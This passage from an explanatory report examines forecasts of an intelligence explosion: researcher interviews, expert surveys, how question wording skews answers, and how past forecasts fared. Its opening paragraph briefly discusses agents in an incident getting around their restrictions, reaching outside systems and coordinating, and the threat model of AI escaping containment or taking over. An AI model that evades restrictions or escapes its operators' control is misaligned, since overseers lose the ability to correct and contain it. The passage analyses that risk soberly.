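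Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. The July agents gained access to outside systems, but this does not show that they could have kept running there once OpenAI stopped running them. They would have needed computers to run on, a way to keep control of those computers, and a way to avoid discovery. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from a local failure to a lasting catastrophe needs its own evidence. The Hugging Face incident provides strong evidence for the early steps, in which agents get around their restrictions and work together, but almost none for the last step, in which people try to stop them and fail.

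## What researchers and forecasters expect

Measurements and accident reports describe AI systems that already exist. To judge whether a runaway is coming, people also ask researchers, who know the technology firsthand, and forecasters, whose earlier predictions anyone can check.

### Researchers on automating their own work

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewer defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. This definition is stricter than Good's, which allows people to take part in the loop.

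Twenty of the 25 researchers put automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path toward it, in which coding assistants improve, AI systems then do parts of the research while people set its direction, and eventually the systems run whole research projects by themselves. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports that 12 of the 21 researchers who gave a clear view expected existing trends to carry AI to the level of human AI researchers. But at some point 16 of the 25 also expressed doubts about explosive growth. These results are compatible because a risk can be urgent even if it is unlikely.

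The researchers disagreed mainly about whether improvements would compound. The paper counts two who clearly dismissed the idea of recursive improvement, so Field's later statement that the researchers do not dispute its possibility is slightly too strong. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to try, and they often expected deciding to be harder for AI.

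One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that models tend to learn what is typical of their data rather than the rare exceptions. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell in advance which ideas are important. A company researcher expected models to reach a point where they can judge their own answers, after which human time would no longer limit progress. None of the standard questions mentioned understanding, though functional understanding would help models judge ideas in advance.

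Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome. Interviewees offered several explanations. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, where they see progress before outsiders do. The companies also have investors to impress. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one interviewee said that people who raise the subject there risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers have better information but also a stronger motive to exaggerate, so the number of people on each side would not show who is right.

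The divide is not absolute. The academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto co-wrote Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

One interviewee, a company researcher, proposed three milestones in losing track of the machines. First, people would be unable to understand how a model works at all. Next, the model would stop producing readable reasoning. Finally, it would achieve things it could not explain even if it tried, just as nobody could fully explain a language model to a ten-year-old. Pessimists argued that companies will want to remove human oversight once doing so improves results, while optimists thought people could still set the goals.

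The numbers from these interviews are only rough. The researchers invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. Many of those who did had already published on self-improvement or knew someone who thought about it. Field alone devised the categories for sorting the answers, and used Claude to classify positions for several of the breakdowns. The interviews are more useful as a record of the reasons people give than as an estimate of how many AI researchers hold each view.

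### A larger survey

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covers many more people. In October 2023 the group wrote to researchers who had published at leading venues, and 2,778 of them answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 percent. Each participant received one of three questions about an intelligence explosion.

One version asked how likely respondents found an argument "to be broadly correct". The argument was that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", better AI "will accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI", and that "over a short period (less than 5 years)" this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Of the 299 who answered, 29 percent chose "likely" or "quite likely", 24 percent "about even chance", and 47 percent "unlikely" or "quite unlikely".

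The other two versions asked participants to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological improvement would then speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years, and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty. The median chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions was 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty.

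None of these questions is exactly about a singularity, because technology could improve ten times faster and then level off, with people still in charge. The survey also predates most of the evidence that AI systems can do AI research, so respondents might answer differently today.

AI Impacts asked another group whether users of a typical leading AI system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices. Only 20 percent of the 912 who answered thought this likely or very likely.

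### How much the wording matters

In the same survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50 percent until 2116. These answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that the two phrases made researchers picture different things.

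A question about catastrophe had a similar result. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10 percent. Failure of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than an AI-caused disaster of any kind. Mentioning it may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

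Analysts' choices also affect the published dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that because each researcher gives only a few combinations of year and probability, analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgment. Even if three researchers each gave a single estimate, of 10, 20 and 150 years, the median would be 20 years but the average would be 60.

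The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of experts, what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. It then reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that this did not match the question. A panelist who thinks rapid progress has a 30 percent chance, and that everyone will recognize it if it happens, could answer 30, the average share over all outcomes, or 0, the most likely share. The institute later corrected the wording in its report, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

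In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The statement now has 1,386 signatures. This shows that the worry is common among people who build AI, but not what share of them hold it, because people who disagree with the statement can't vote against it.

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35 percent of respondents to an AI Impacts survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two questions differ enough that the size of any shift is uncertain.

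### A vote on whether machines can understand

In 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. They split almost evenly. The poll came before ChatGPT, and many leading models now learn from images as well as text, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

The split could mean that half of the researchers expected more from such models than the other half did. It could also mean that they agreed completely about what the models would do but defined understanding differently. A researcher who meant functional understanding could say yes because a model might build an internal representation of a board game from lists of moves. A colleague who meant conscious understanding could accept that result and still say no. Asking more people would not show which explanation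 is right, but asking each of them what a model would have to do to count as understanding might.

A vote also cannot settle what "understand" should mean. If 90 percent of language researchers agreed that machines understand, Searle would reply that they were using the word for something the man in the Chinese Room could do. The researchers are good judges of what a model can do, but their expertise gives them no special authority over whether that counts as understanding.

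### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts with dates are easier to check. In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and nobody did. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If "more likely than not" meant 60 percent, Good's score is 0.36, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. However, a single miss at 60 percent is weak evidence that a forecaster's reasoning was bad.

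Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. It may be difficult to judge whether the forecast was right, because AI systems already surpass people at many tasks but not at others.

Unlike Good, recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a forecaster who allowed six to 18 months for what they promised in six would have done well.

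The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

Programming forecasts were also too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33 percent of the hard problems on a programming test by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one recent set of these problems, though later sets may be harder.

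Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Todd had also misjudged how test scores rise, since going from 2 to 4 percent can take about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. A score that starts at 2 percent and doubles four times reaches 32 percent, but a forecaster who expects the first two-point gain to repeat each time would predict only 10 percent.

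Some people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 percent. They were grading a scenario they had helped write, but Todd also considers it one of the most accurate forecasts. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

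This record does not show that current forecasts are also too slow. The misses are related, because anyone who expected the older, slower trend to return would have been wrong on nearly every test. Forecasters have since adjusted, so correcting again for the same mistake would make their forecasts too fast. The forecasts were also mostly about test scores and revenue, which a person could have predicted perfectly without knowing whether a runaway was coming.

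### The present range

Many people revised their forecasts in November 2026 because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) collected several of the new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause.

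The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published the same month, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

Patel's and Erdil's dates differ partly because they are forecasting different events. AI could match the best AI researchers in 2028 and still need another twelve years to take over every other kind of work, because factories, laboratories and hospitals change more slowly than software. But Patel also expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, so the two also disagree about how quickly ability in AI research would spread to other fields.

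Patel's and Erdil's medians also make their forecasts look further apart than they are. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If nothing of the kind has happened by then, Patel's forecast for AI researchers will probably look too early, while Erdil will have been right to think it unlikely. An explosion before 2029 would still be consistent with Erdil's forecast, which treated it as unlikely but possible.
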